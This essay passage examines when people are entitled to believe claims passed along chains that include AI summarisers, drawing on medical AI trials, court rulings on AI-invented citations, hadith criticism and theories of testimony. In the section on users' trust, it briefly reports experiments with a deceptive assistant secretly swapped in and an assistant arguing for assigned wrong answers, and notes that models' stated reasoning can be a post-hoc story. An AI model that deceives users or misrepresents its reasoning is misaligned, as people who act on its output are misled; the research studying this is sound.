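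The case for fewer overrides has grown stronger as the systems have improved. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study, published in *Science* that October, in which Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with GPT-4, found that doctors who could consult the model scored barely higher than doctors who could not, while the model alone scored well above both groups.

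Suppose a doctor reviews MAI-DxO's answers to 100 of the very hard cases, 83 of them right and 17 wrong. Like the careful checker, the doctor rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers (13.6) and 5 percent of the right ones (about 4.2). Rejecting a wrong answer adds a correct diagnosis only if the doctor can supply it. If the doctor does so 36 percent of the time, the review gains 4.9 correct diagnoses and loses 4.2, which is hardly worth the doctor's time. If the doctor catches only 20 percent of the wrong answers, the review gains 1.2 and loses 4.2. Even these gains may be too high, since the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average for doctors too.

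This is a serious argument against letting a doctor's first impression overrule such a system. But the study compared the system with physicians working separately and did not measure what physicians do when they review its answers, so it doesn't show that review is useless. A doctor who disagrees with the system can also order another test or call a specialist. The argument is weaker in the drug chain, where the trial report can settle whether the summary is faithful. A nurse can notice that the report uses "lowered" where the summary uses "prevents" without relying on her own medical judgement over the summariser's.

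### What courts and a conference require

English judges have put the burden of checking a claim on the lawyer who presents it to the court. In June 2025 the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited invented authorities. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Linklaters' *AI check your cites Ayinde judgement* reports that 18 of the 45 cases on the claimant's list did not exist.

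The court held that lawyers must check AI research whether they did it themselves or took it from someone else. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence* explains that the judges saw no difference between this duty and a senior lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee or pupil barrister. According to the law firm CMS, the judges also specified the sources to check against: official legislation databases, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and reputable legal publishers. Asking the AI system again, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did, would not count as a check.

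The High Court thus applied "recheck everything" to a single link, the lawyer who vouches for the claim. That seems sensible, because the lawyer has the training and the databases, and the client usually has neither. Courts elsewhere have also refused to let lawyers shift responsibility to an assistant. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) describes a Nevada case from December 2025 in which a lawyer cited five nonexistent or invalid authorities that came from his paralegal's use of AI. The judge struck the briefs, made him pay the other side's costs and had a copy of the order sent to the state bar. *Case Law AI*, a case digest by the New Zealand Law Society, includes a decision that holds a solicitor accountable for work done by staff.

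In *Cork v Smith*, a later English case that Mondaq reports, the judge went further and wrote that lawyers cannot outsource "the process of legal research or of legal reasoning" to AI. It is hard to dispute that lawyers must answer for the work, but the judge's rule may become poor advice on how to do it if AI systems become better at research than the lawyers who check them.

A lawyer who looks up every case can still miss serious errors. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* points out that a real case may not support the argument, and that the AI system may have left out an important case on the other side. The *Lacey* brief, for example, attributed a long and very helpful quotation to *National Steel Products*, a real decision, but when Wilner read the decision, the quoted words were not in it. Similarly, a nurse who confirms that the journal published the drug trial does not yet know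 whether the drug prevents relapse.

Other judges want lawyers to pass on a record of their checks. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires people to identify which parts of a document AI generated, name the tools, and certify that they have checked every citation. Disclosure would have helped in *Lacey*, where K&L Gates might have treated the outline differently if it had known the source. But people may sign a certificate without reading it. A certificate helps most if it names the checks, because a false statement would then be easy to expose.

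American evidence law has a much older rule for reports inside reports. *Hearsay* is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. Under Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when one such statement contains another, each needs its own ground for admission. Suppose a hospital record contains a nurse's note that a patient complained of dizziness. The complaint can be admitted because patients have good reason to be truthful when they seek treatment, and the note can be admitted because hospitals routinely keep such records. If either ground fails, the court will not accept the record as proof that the patient was dizzy.

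Rule 805 resembles the rule that each link should check its own step, and it has a similar weakness. Five layers can each have an adequate ground and still make poor evidence together, because the chances of error accumulate. The court leaves that problem to whoever weighs the evidence once it is admitted. An AI summary also fits the rule awkwardly, since the federal rules define a statement as something a person makes. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeals court held that a location marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, leaving only the question of whether the program worked properly. If AI links were treated the same way, anyone relying on one would need evidence that it is accurate, much as they would for an instrument.

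STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tests whether authors understand what they are passing on. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video is a weak check on a proof's correctness, because a fluent speaker can explain a faulty proof. A proof assistant would be far stricter. But the video does ensure that a named person has had to make sense of the paper. A similar requirement would probably have made a lawyer read *National Steel Products* before citing it.

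### Judging each transmitter by name

Muslim scholars developed an elaborate system for judging a chain link by link. A *hadith* is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, and it normally comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. In the thirteenth century, Ibn al-Salah gave what became the standard definition of a sound hadith. The chain must have no gaps, and every transmitter must be upright and accurate. The report must also be free of hidden defects and must not conflict with more reliable ones.

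To apply these conditions, scholars compiled biographical dictionaries that recorded when transmitters lived, whom they studied with and how good their memories were. In the fifteenth century Ibn Hajar sorted thousands of transmitters into twelve grades. Scholars disagreed about how much proof of contact to require. Al-Bukhari, who compiled the most respected collection, wanted evidence that two adjacent transmitters in a chain had actually met, whereas his student Muslim required only that they had lived at the same time and could have met.

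Scholars also looked for the link that had introduced an error. Yahya ibn Ma'in, a ninth-century critic, is said to have collected one teacher's reports from more than a dozen of his students. If all the students had the same mistake, he blamed the teacher, and if one differed from the rest, he blamed that student. A hospital could similarly have several systems summarise one extract. If every summary lacked the 12 weeks, the hospital would check the extract first, although systems that all tend to drop durations would produce the same pattern.

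The critics also checked the wording. A transmitter who said "he told me" was claiming direct contact, while "from so-and-so" left room for a missing person in between. Using the vague form to conceal such a gap was called *tadlis*, and scholars were suspicious of transmitters known for it. The nurse's "this is what the study found" also leaves room for someone in between, though she isn't concealing anything on purpose.

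Grading transmitters does not protect against someone who invents a report and attributes it to highly graded ones. Ignaz Goldziher and Joseph Schacht argued that people fabricated or extended many chains in this way, while Harald Motzki and others have traced some reports to earlier dates than Schacht allowed. With AI systems, forgery may be a smaller problem than changes to the systems themselves. Ibn Hajar could grade a man on a completed life, but a company can replace a model overnight and keep its name. A useful record of a model's reliability would have to give the version and the instructions the model received. It would measure only accuracy, because it is unclear what uprightness would be in a summariser.

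### Who answers when everyone contributed?

A complete list of the links doesn't settle who is responsible when several of them contributed to a mistake. *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* (Palermos, 2022) addresses this question by examining groups whose members constantly respond to each other, such as research teams. A team settles by trial and error into a way of working that usually produces true beliefs, and its members monitor each other as they work. For example, if an experimenter delivers data with weak peaks, the mathematician notices and alerts the physicist.

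Palermos argues that the team's reliability and responsibility both come from this interaction, so they belong to the team rather than to its individual members. When the team gets something wrong, the person who made the mistake may bear some of the blame, but the team always bears some too, because its means of catching mistakes also failed. An organisation that only replaces the careless person leaves that weakness in place.

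Palermos also considers the more radical view that individuals in such a group bear no epistemic responsibility. Wikipedia is reliable because many readers remove falsehoods, not because its contributors are experts, so perhaps nobody should blame a contributor when a false sentence survives. Palermos leaves this open, but adds that individuals could still be morally or legally responsible for breaking their commitments to the group.

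Wilner's order in *Lacey* fits the theory well. He called the episode "a collective debacle", declined to punish any individual lawyer and held both firms liable. The High Court in *Ayinde* took a similar view of organisations. CMS reports that the court told their leaders to take practical and effective measures.

In *Knowledge from AI*, which the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (SERRC, 2025) published in November, Palermos asks whether systems such as ChatGPT can transmit knowledge, and how to distribute responsibility for what they produce. The essay starts from John Greco's idea of "massively shared agency" and uses it to challenge the assumption that AI cannot testify because it has no intentions. According to Shimabukuro (2026), whose account of the essay Claude helped to write, Greco applies the idea to Wikipedia and Google Search, and Palermos treats generative AI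 as a special kind of epistemic collaboration whose participants include users around the world. If the patient's daughter asks who stands behind the summary, the answer would then be a very large group that includes the people who built the system and perhaps the nurse who uses it.

The answer is of limited help here. On Palermos's own account, a research team is responsible because its members keep responding to each other, whereas the drug chain runs in one direction. The investigators never see the summary, and the nurse has no way to tell the summariser's developers that it dropped an age limit. Wikipedia is a poor comparison for a similar reason. When a reader corrects a false sentence there, the next reader sees the correction. A chatbot's answer may have only one reader, and feedback that improves next year's model doesn't help the patient who has already believed it.

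A further difficulty is that a group that includes an opaque model can monitor only the model's results, whereas a mathematician can spot weak peaks because they know what good data look like. Koskinen counts earlier work by Palermos and Duncan Pritchard among the accounts that do not overcome this difficulty.

Sharing responsibility widely need not leave each person with very little. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* argues that people who hand research work to AI remain as responsible as before for mistakes in the final product, even if the makers of the AI are sometimes responsible too. This seems right, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among the people who share it. Wilner made the two firms "jointly and severally" liable, so State Farm could demand the full $31,100 from either of them. A hospital and the company that supplies its summariser could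 likewise each owe patients a proper check.

If Palermos is right about what makes a group responsible, the remedy is to let later links challenge what earlier links pass on. For scientific information, *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers* similarly favours many human intermediaries who contest each other's claims, with AI as only one more intermediary. In the hospital, this could simply mean that a pharmacist can withdraw a summary and a nurse knows whom to call about it.

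### What to verify and what to hand on

The table assigns each link the checks that later links cannot make. Where several people could make a check, the table assigns it to a named pharmacist. If a link is an AI system, the people who run it are responsible for its checks. Every link passes on the trial's own sentence so that readers can compare it with any rewording they doubt. Every link also states what nobody has checked, because readers can easily mistake a gap in the record for a check that found no problems.

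| Link | What to verify | Exact wording | Source | Qualifications | Checks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | The extract against the full trial report, and whether the journal has retracted it | The sentence that states the main result, copied | Title, journal, date and page | Under 65; 12 weeks; any patients who left early | "Compared with the full report", or "abstract only" |
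| Summariser | Every sentence against the report as well as the extract, especially the verbs | The copied sentence beside the plain-language version | The same reference, plus the system's version | All of those in the extract, with technical terms explained | Which sentences someone compared, and any edits since |
| Pharmacist | Age limit, duration, size of the effect and missing patients, noted from the report before reading the summary | The approved text, unchanged | The report itself, or a copy the nurse can open | Which patients the trial tells us nothing about | Name, date, version approved, and anything left unchecked |
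| Nurse | Whether this patient resembles those in the trial, and whether the approval covers the current text | "In adults under 65, it lowered the rate of relapse over 12 weeks." | "This comes from the hospital's summary of one trial." | "Nobody in the trial was your age." | "Our pharmacist compared it with the trial. I haven't." |

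## When is the end user entitled to believe the output?

If every link passes on what it should, the patient hears that the drug lowered the rate of relapse over 12 weeks in adults under 65, that a pharmacist compared this with the trial, and that nobody in the trial was the patient's age. Most patients hear much less. Suppose this one hears only what the trial found, in a sentence that an AI system wrote and the nurse read out. The sentence is accurate, but the patient could not have told it apart from a garbled one. Theories of testimony disagree about what justifies a belief, and so about whether the patient is entitled to believe the sentence.

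### Evidence that is not more testimony

A local reductionist, such as Fricker, wants evidence about this source that does not itself rest on somebody's word. The patient may have quite a lot of it about the nurse. Last month the nurse warned that a tablet would cause drowsiness, and it did. The patient has also watched her compare a wristband with a chart before giving an injection.

None of this is evidence about the summariser. The patient learns about the hospital's policy, the supplier's reputation and any published tests through more testimony. One way round this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Peter Lipton and others, is inference to the best explanation. The patient could reason that garbled summaries would have led to complaints, so the best explanation for why the hospital still uses the system is that its summaries are mostly right. That works for errors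 that people discover, but a missing age limit may harm patients for years without anyone tracing the harm to a summary.

The patient could also test the summariser by comparing the age limits in ten summaries with those in the ten trial reports. Both texts are testimony, but the patient would observe directly whether they match. Ten matches would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that gets one age limit in ten wrong would pass all ten comparisons about 35 percent of the time. It would pass 30 about 4 percent of the time. Comparing the summary the patient is relying on with its own trial report would be more useful. Even then, the patient would be taking the investigators' word for what happened in the trial.

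A strict local reductionist should therefore say that the patient is not justified. This verdict is harsh because it applies to most of what patients believe about medicine. A more lenient hybrid view in the encyclopedia requires only that the hearer have enough evidence to make trusting the speaker not irrational, and that the speaker be reliable. The patient's experience of the nurse probably meets the first requirement. The second requires the chain to be reliable, and the patient cannot tell whether it is.

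### Five ways of judging an unfamiliar source

A patient who asks a chatbot instead of the nurse has even less basis for believing the answer. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five methods people use to judge claims from strangers on the internet and argues that none of them works for chatbots. The main example is ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, so some of the objections apply to newer chatbots better than others do.

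Readers often rely on *authority*, believing an established reference work and distrusting a disreputable site. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but not of the world they write about. A language model trained on chess commentary might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Magnus adds that real citations come from looking up library records, which ChatGPT did not do for the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*. Many current systems do look things up, so that part of the objection doesn't apply to them. The rest is also weaker if authority means a proven record in some field. Microsoft's diagnostic system has such a record on difficult cases, whether it models the world or only what people write. But the patient would need to know whether the chatbot on their phone has a record like that.

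Plausible style is a useful clue with human writers, since someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics. But a language model can imitate a physicist's prose whether or not the content is right. Nothing since 2023 has weakened this objection to trusting a model's output because of its style.

Magnus thinks checking for *plausible content* can give a reader reason to reject a chatbot's claim but not to believe it. Asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, ChatGPT named its proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong from the name alone. A plausible claim deserves some belief when a person sincerely asserts it, but a chatbot gives no sign of whether it is asserting or guessing. Its stated confidence could help readers tell the difference if that confidence were accurate. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on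 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but the most accurate model was not the best at judging its own accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports wrong answers that models rated close to 0 percent likely to be correct when a user proposed them, but as high as 60 percent when the models had given those answers themselves.

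Magnus uses *calibration* to mean testing a source on what the reader already knows. This works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ends. But ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then go badly wrong on the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. This is still a danger with a chatbot that answers questions on everything, but less of one with a system that performs a single task on a document it is given. A nurse who knows five trials well and finds the system's summaries of all five accurate has some reason to trust its summary of a sixth.

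The remaining method is *sampling*, or believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who also consults traditional sources does not need the chatbot. The first point is slightly too strong, because agreement adds some support even when two sources share many of their errors. The second point is weaker when the chatbot provides links, since it may find in seconds a page that would have taken the patient an hour to find. But a patient who then believes the page is using the chatbot to find a source, not trusting the chatbot itself.

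Magnus ends by advising people not to trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. "I opened the link and the trial report gives the same age limit" is such a reason. Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot.

### Does fluent text come from a rational source?

Non-reductionists do not require the patient to have such a reason. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, people are entitled by default to believe what is intelligible and presented as true. Begby explains in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays, that hearers form beliefs instinctively, and that the principle describes their right to do so rather than a premise they reason from. Read literally, the principle covers the AI summary, which meets both conditions.

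Burge's argument for the principle is harder to apply to AI. Graham sets it out in two steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes a being that uses reasons in forming its beliefs and intentions.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because in normal conditions such a being has mostly true beliefs and passes them on.

The second step has a gap, since a rational being can have good reasons to lie. Burge replies that reason has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. Lying goes against that function, so a hearer with no evidence of special circumstances may presume that the speaker is sincere.

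Graham points out that the argument would apply to a Martian or an intelligent blob, so it would also apply to a language model that had beliefs and intentions. If current models have neither, fluent text is no longer a good sign of a rational source, and the first step fails for AI output. A defender might answer that the rational sources are the people whose writing the model learned from or is summarising. That seems right for a sentence copied from the trial report, but it does not cover "prevents relapse", which nobody earlier in the chain had presented as true.

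The patient may keep the entitlement anyway, since on Burge's view it can survive an unnoticed departure from normal conditions. For Graham, the normal conditions for understanding speech are those in which the ability formed, in human evolution and in each person's childhood. Today's adults learned to talk from people, so a patient who wrongly assumes that a pharmacist wrote the summary is outside normal conditions without knowing it, and remains entitled. A patient who knows that an AI system wrote it has some reason to ask whether the usual presumption holds. For children who now learn to talk partly from AI systems, AI speech could be part of the normal conditions. They would then be entitled to accept what they hear only if speech in those conditions, including the AI speech, is reliable.

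Graham doubts Burge's argument even for human speakers, because something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive. Similarly, a summariser built to produce true statements might do so often enough to be worth buying, yet still be unreliable.

People find it easy to treat a chatbot as a rational source. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues borrow the philosopher Don Ihde's term "quasi-other" for a machine that people relate to somewhat as they would to a person. A chatbot pauses as if it were thinking, calls itself "I" and concedes mistakes, but these behaviours are not evidence that its answers are right. When Heersmink asked ChatGPT in March 2023 for the date of the *Mona Lisa*, it gave 1802, about three centuries too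 late.

### Staying alert

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson accept a presumptive right to believe but give it only to hearers who stay alert for signs of error. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, the hearer must be "counterfactually sensitive" to defeaters, meaning that they would have noticed a warning sign if there had been one. Suppose two patients hear the same accurate sentence from the nurse. If she had instead said that the drug cured everybody in a day, one would have questioned it and the other would have accepted it. Only the first has the right to believe what she actually said.

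This is a good answer to the charge of gullibility, but it helps only if errors leave signs that people notice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with objectively correct answers, along with an imaginary AI system's response to each. Some of the wrong responses contradicted themselves. In one, the system said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 83 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still did so 70 percent of the time when it was not.

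Trust may reduce alertness. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more made less use of the evidence it offered. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest, but it suggests a difficulty for Goldberg and Henderson, who want hearers to trust and monitor at the same time.

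When a summary leaves out an age limit, nothing in it alerts the patient to the omission. Watching for signs of error can therefore entitle the patient to believe the summary without making that belief any more likely to be true.

### Does users' confidence track accuracy?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. The 301 participants saw a model's answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When the explanations were the models' ordinary ones, participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right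 answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The models thus contained useful information about their own reliability that their prose did not convey.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Participants judged how likely an answer was to be correct more accurately when its wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" appearing when the probability was low. Their own answers were no more accurate, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful usually had no better one. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

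*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which talking to an AI assistant taught people nothing about its reliability unless they found out whether it had been right. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 percent and 48 percent. The experiment probably exaggerates how often people are misled, because ordinary chatbots do not argue for falsehoods on instruction and the questions were chosen to be difficult. But patients rarely get feedback either, since someone who takes a drug and does not relapse cannot tell whether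 the drug was responsible.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey, found that using these models was the strongest predictor of trusting their output. This result is hard to interpret because regular users may have learned that the answers are good, may only have grown used to them, or may have trusted the models from the start. Users can also stay confident after a system becomes unreliable. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), a deceptive assistant silently replaced a helpful one in the last round. Accuracy dropped to about 20 percent among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, while participants' confidence stayed roughly the same.

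Linked sources have mixed effects. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to bare answers reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent and raised agreement with right ones from 67 to 73 percent. The links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the AI was wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments with similarly mixed results. In one, sources helped people find errors, while in another, citations raised trust despite weak support.

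Expertise does not remove the problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology an AI assistant that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. But when the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, those who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for another. Still, a patient is unlikely to judge a medical citation better than a dermatologist does.

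### Which process has to be reliable?

For a reliabilist, how the patient's belief was formed matters more than how confident the patient is. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. The patient does not need to know that the process is reliable, or even that it included an AI system. A careless patient may therefore be justified if the chain is reliable, but care does not justify a belief produced by an unreliable chain.

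Durán and Formanek defend relying on opaque but validated processes with a version of this idea, which they developed for computer simulations and call *computational reliabilism*. The signs of reliability they accept include tests against known results, checks that small changes do not upset the output, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. A hospital could collect all of these for a summariser by comparing summaries with trial reports, rewording a report without altering the facts to see whether the summary still includes the age limit, logging corrections, and asking pharmacists which omissions matter. This evidence would justify the hospital's trust in the system. The patient has seen none of it, so their trust would be justified only if Goldman is right that reliability itself is enough.

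A reliabilist also has to say which process must be reliable. Suppose the summariser's model gets 97 percent of all its summaries right, but only 90 percent of its summaries of drug trials. When its instructions ask for the age limit, it gets that detail right 98 percent of the time, but the whole chain, including the extract and the nurse, delivers the right age limit only 85 percent of the time. The patient's belief results from all of these processes. If justification requires 95 percent reliability, the patient is justified under two of these descriptions but not the other two. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and they have not agreed on a solution.

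How reliable a chain seems depends on how it is described, and some descriptions are better than others. Describing only the model leaves out too much, because an accurate summary of a fraudulent report still leads to a false belief. An accurate summarizer is only *conditionally* reliable, meaning that its outputs tend to be true when its inputs are. Describing a single run with a single prompt is too narrow, since any process that ran once and came out right would count as perfectly reliable. The whole chain from the trial to the nurse caused the patient's belief, so the best measure of reliability is how often chains like it deliver true claims of this kind.

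Magnus doubts that such figures make sense for chatbots, because companies keep changing them and results vary with the topic and the wording of the question. This is a good reason not to give a single figure for "ChatGPT", but it is less of a problem for a hospital that uses only one version, one set of instructions and one type of document.

A more basic objection comes from Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a clairvoyant who has no idea that he has this power. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process but does not seem reasonable from his perspective. A patient who believes an unsigned web page that careful pharmacologists happen to have written is in much the same position.

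### Having the answer without the reasons

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that reliability matters but is not enough for *reflective knowledge*, which requires a true belief, access to good reasons for it, and awareness that one's way of forming it is reliable. For example, someone who accepts that there are infinities of different sizes because mathematicians have proved it does not have reflective knowledge of it unless they follow the proof. In Hila's view, language models pass on conclusions that people have already justified, but cannot supply the understanding that justified them.

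Hila accepts that nobody could have reflective knowledge of everything. Commuters, for example, cross a bridge without checking the engineer's equations. People therefore have a duty to apply the highest standards in their own field and to keep evaluating the sources they rely on outside it. The pharmacist should understand why 12 weeks of results do not support a claim about a year. The patient does not need to understand this, but should have some idea why the hospital's summaries deserve trust.

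Hila warns that people who can get correct answers without effort will stop learning the reasons, until too few people can evaluate the sources. This is a prediction, not a measured effect. Hila's claim that models cannot evaluate evidence also looks less secure now that AI systems can search the literature and check their own work. But the distinction between having a correct answer and knowing the reasons for it is still useful for the patient. "It works" and "it worked in people under 65, and I'm 70" may both accurately relay the source, but only the second gives the patient a reason to ask the doctor another question.

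### Do higher stakes demand more?

Magnus remarks in passing that a sincere and plausible assertion may be enough to justify belief, especially when little depends on it. Keith DeRose's bank example illustrates how the stakes can matter. On a Friday, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and concludes that he can pay in a cheque tomorrow. If nothing depends on the date, he seems to know that the bank will be open. If an important payment will fail unless the money is there by Monday, it seems he should go in and ask, although his memory is just as good.

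Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath conclude that stakes affect justification, because people are justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. The more traditional view is that justification depends on the evidence, while the stakes determine how much evidence someone needs before acting.

The traditional view can explain most of what changes for the patient. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a summary is wrong, and a 20-minute check would reveal any error. If an error would cause an hour of mild nausea, the check prevents three minutes of nausea on average, which is not worth 20 minutes of checking. If an error would cause three months of illness, the check prevents about 110 hours of illness on average. The chance of error is the same in both cases, so we can explain why the patient should check in the second case without saying that the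 patient's justification has changed.

Fantl and McGrath's view has an odd consequence for chains. A healthy friend who reads the summary out of curiosity could be justified in believing it, and could repeat it to the patient at no risk to themselves. But the patient, who has to decide whether to stop another medicine, would not be justified in believing the same words on the same grounds. The later uses of a claim are seldom known when it is passed on. Whichever view is right, this is a reason to pass on a claim together with how well it has been checked.

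### Three other cases

The theories differ more clearly if we vary the source. In one case, the patient finds the same accurate sentence on an anonymous website with no references. In another, the patient has read the hospital's published audits, which show that the current version of its summariser gave the right age limit and duration in 490 of 500 summaries. In the third, the patient can see a conflict between the AI summary, which reports fewer relapses with the drug, and the leaflet in the box, which reports no benefit.

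| Theory | Nurse reads out the AI summary | Anonymous website | Published audits | Visible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reductionism | Doubtful, as the evidence is only about the nurse | No | Yes, if the patient's own experience supports trusting the hospital's figures | No |
| Burge's entitlement | Yes, at least if the patient has no reason to suspect an unusual source | Yes, unless something about the site raises a doubt | Yes | Not until something settles the conflict |
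| Goldberg and Henderson | Yes, if the patient would have noticed signs of error | Only for an alert reader, who may well distrust the site | Yes, on the same condition | No, since an alert patient would see the problem |
| Reliabilism | Yes, if the whole chain is reliable | Yes, if the site is reliable, even if the patient has no idea that it is | Yes, if the links outside the audit are reliable too | Usually no, as most versions let a reason for doubt defeat the belief |
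| Hila's reflective knowledge | No, though the relay may be reliable | No | Closer, as the patient has a reason to trust the source but not the trial's evidence | No, and the patient should compare the sources |

The theories differ most on anonymous websites. Reliabilism seems to make it too easy for the patient to be entitled to believe what they read there. So does Burge's principle, unless anonymity on the internet already counts as a reason for doubt, as it probably should for most adults.

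On nearly every view, audits improve the patient's position, but they cover only what the auditors tested. Ten errors in 500 summaries is an error rate of 2 percent for the summariser. That rate does not include mistakes in the extract or in what the nurse says, and it is no longer a good guide once the supplier changes the model.

On all five theories, the patient should not rely on the summary alone when the sources visibly conflict. Seeing the conflict is useful because it may lead the patient to ask a pharmacist who knows that the leaflet describes older patients. If a chatbot blends the two sources into one paragraph that hides the conflict, the patient loses their best reason to ask.

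### Making AI systems trustworthy as sources

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose standards that would give users better grounds for belief. They take a broadly reliabilist position, on which a system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth if it tracks the truth reliably. They argue that a trustworthy system needs what they call competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

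For *competence*, they want developers to agree on minimum standards in each field before release, with experts supervising the tests. A system should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and should update related claims when one fact changes. It should also be able to assess the other AI systems it takes information from, along what they call the "epistemic supply chain". In the hospital, that would mean testing the research agent and the summariser together instead of certifying each alone. The joint test would provide the figure a reliabilist needs, and a less strict reductionist could use it too if the results reached patients.

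*Falsifiability* means that the system presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. On request, it would show its evidence, how it chose that evidence, how much weight it gave to conflicting results, and what would change its conclusion. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* makes a similar demand. Such a record could give the pharmacist the reasons that Hila thinks a bare relay leaves out. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models' step-by-step reasoning can be a plausible story produced after the model has already reached its answer. The pharmacist should therefore check the cited evidence rather than rely on the system's account of its own thinking.

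*Virtuous behaviour* includes truthfulness, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and correcting mistakes. Marchal and colleagues define these by what a system does, so it would not need a conscience or beliefs. If a summariser reliably wrote "I'm not sure this applies to people over 65" when it had reason to be unsure, its words would carry some of the information that Steyvers and colleagues found inside the models but missing from their output. A defender of the assurance view would still not be satisfied, because they want somebody to answer for the claim.

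The proposal also calls for technical records of where information came from, so that a user or another system could detect a break in the chain. These records would protect the patient only if someone checked them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the source was one click away, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.
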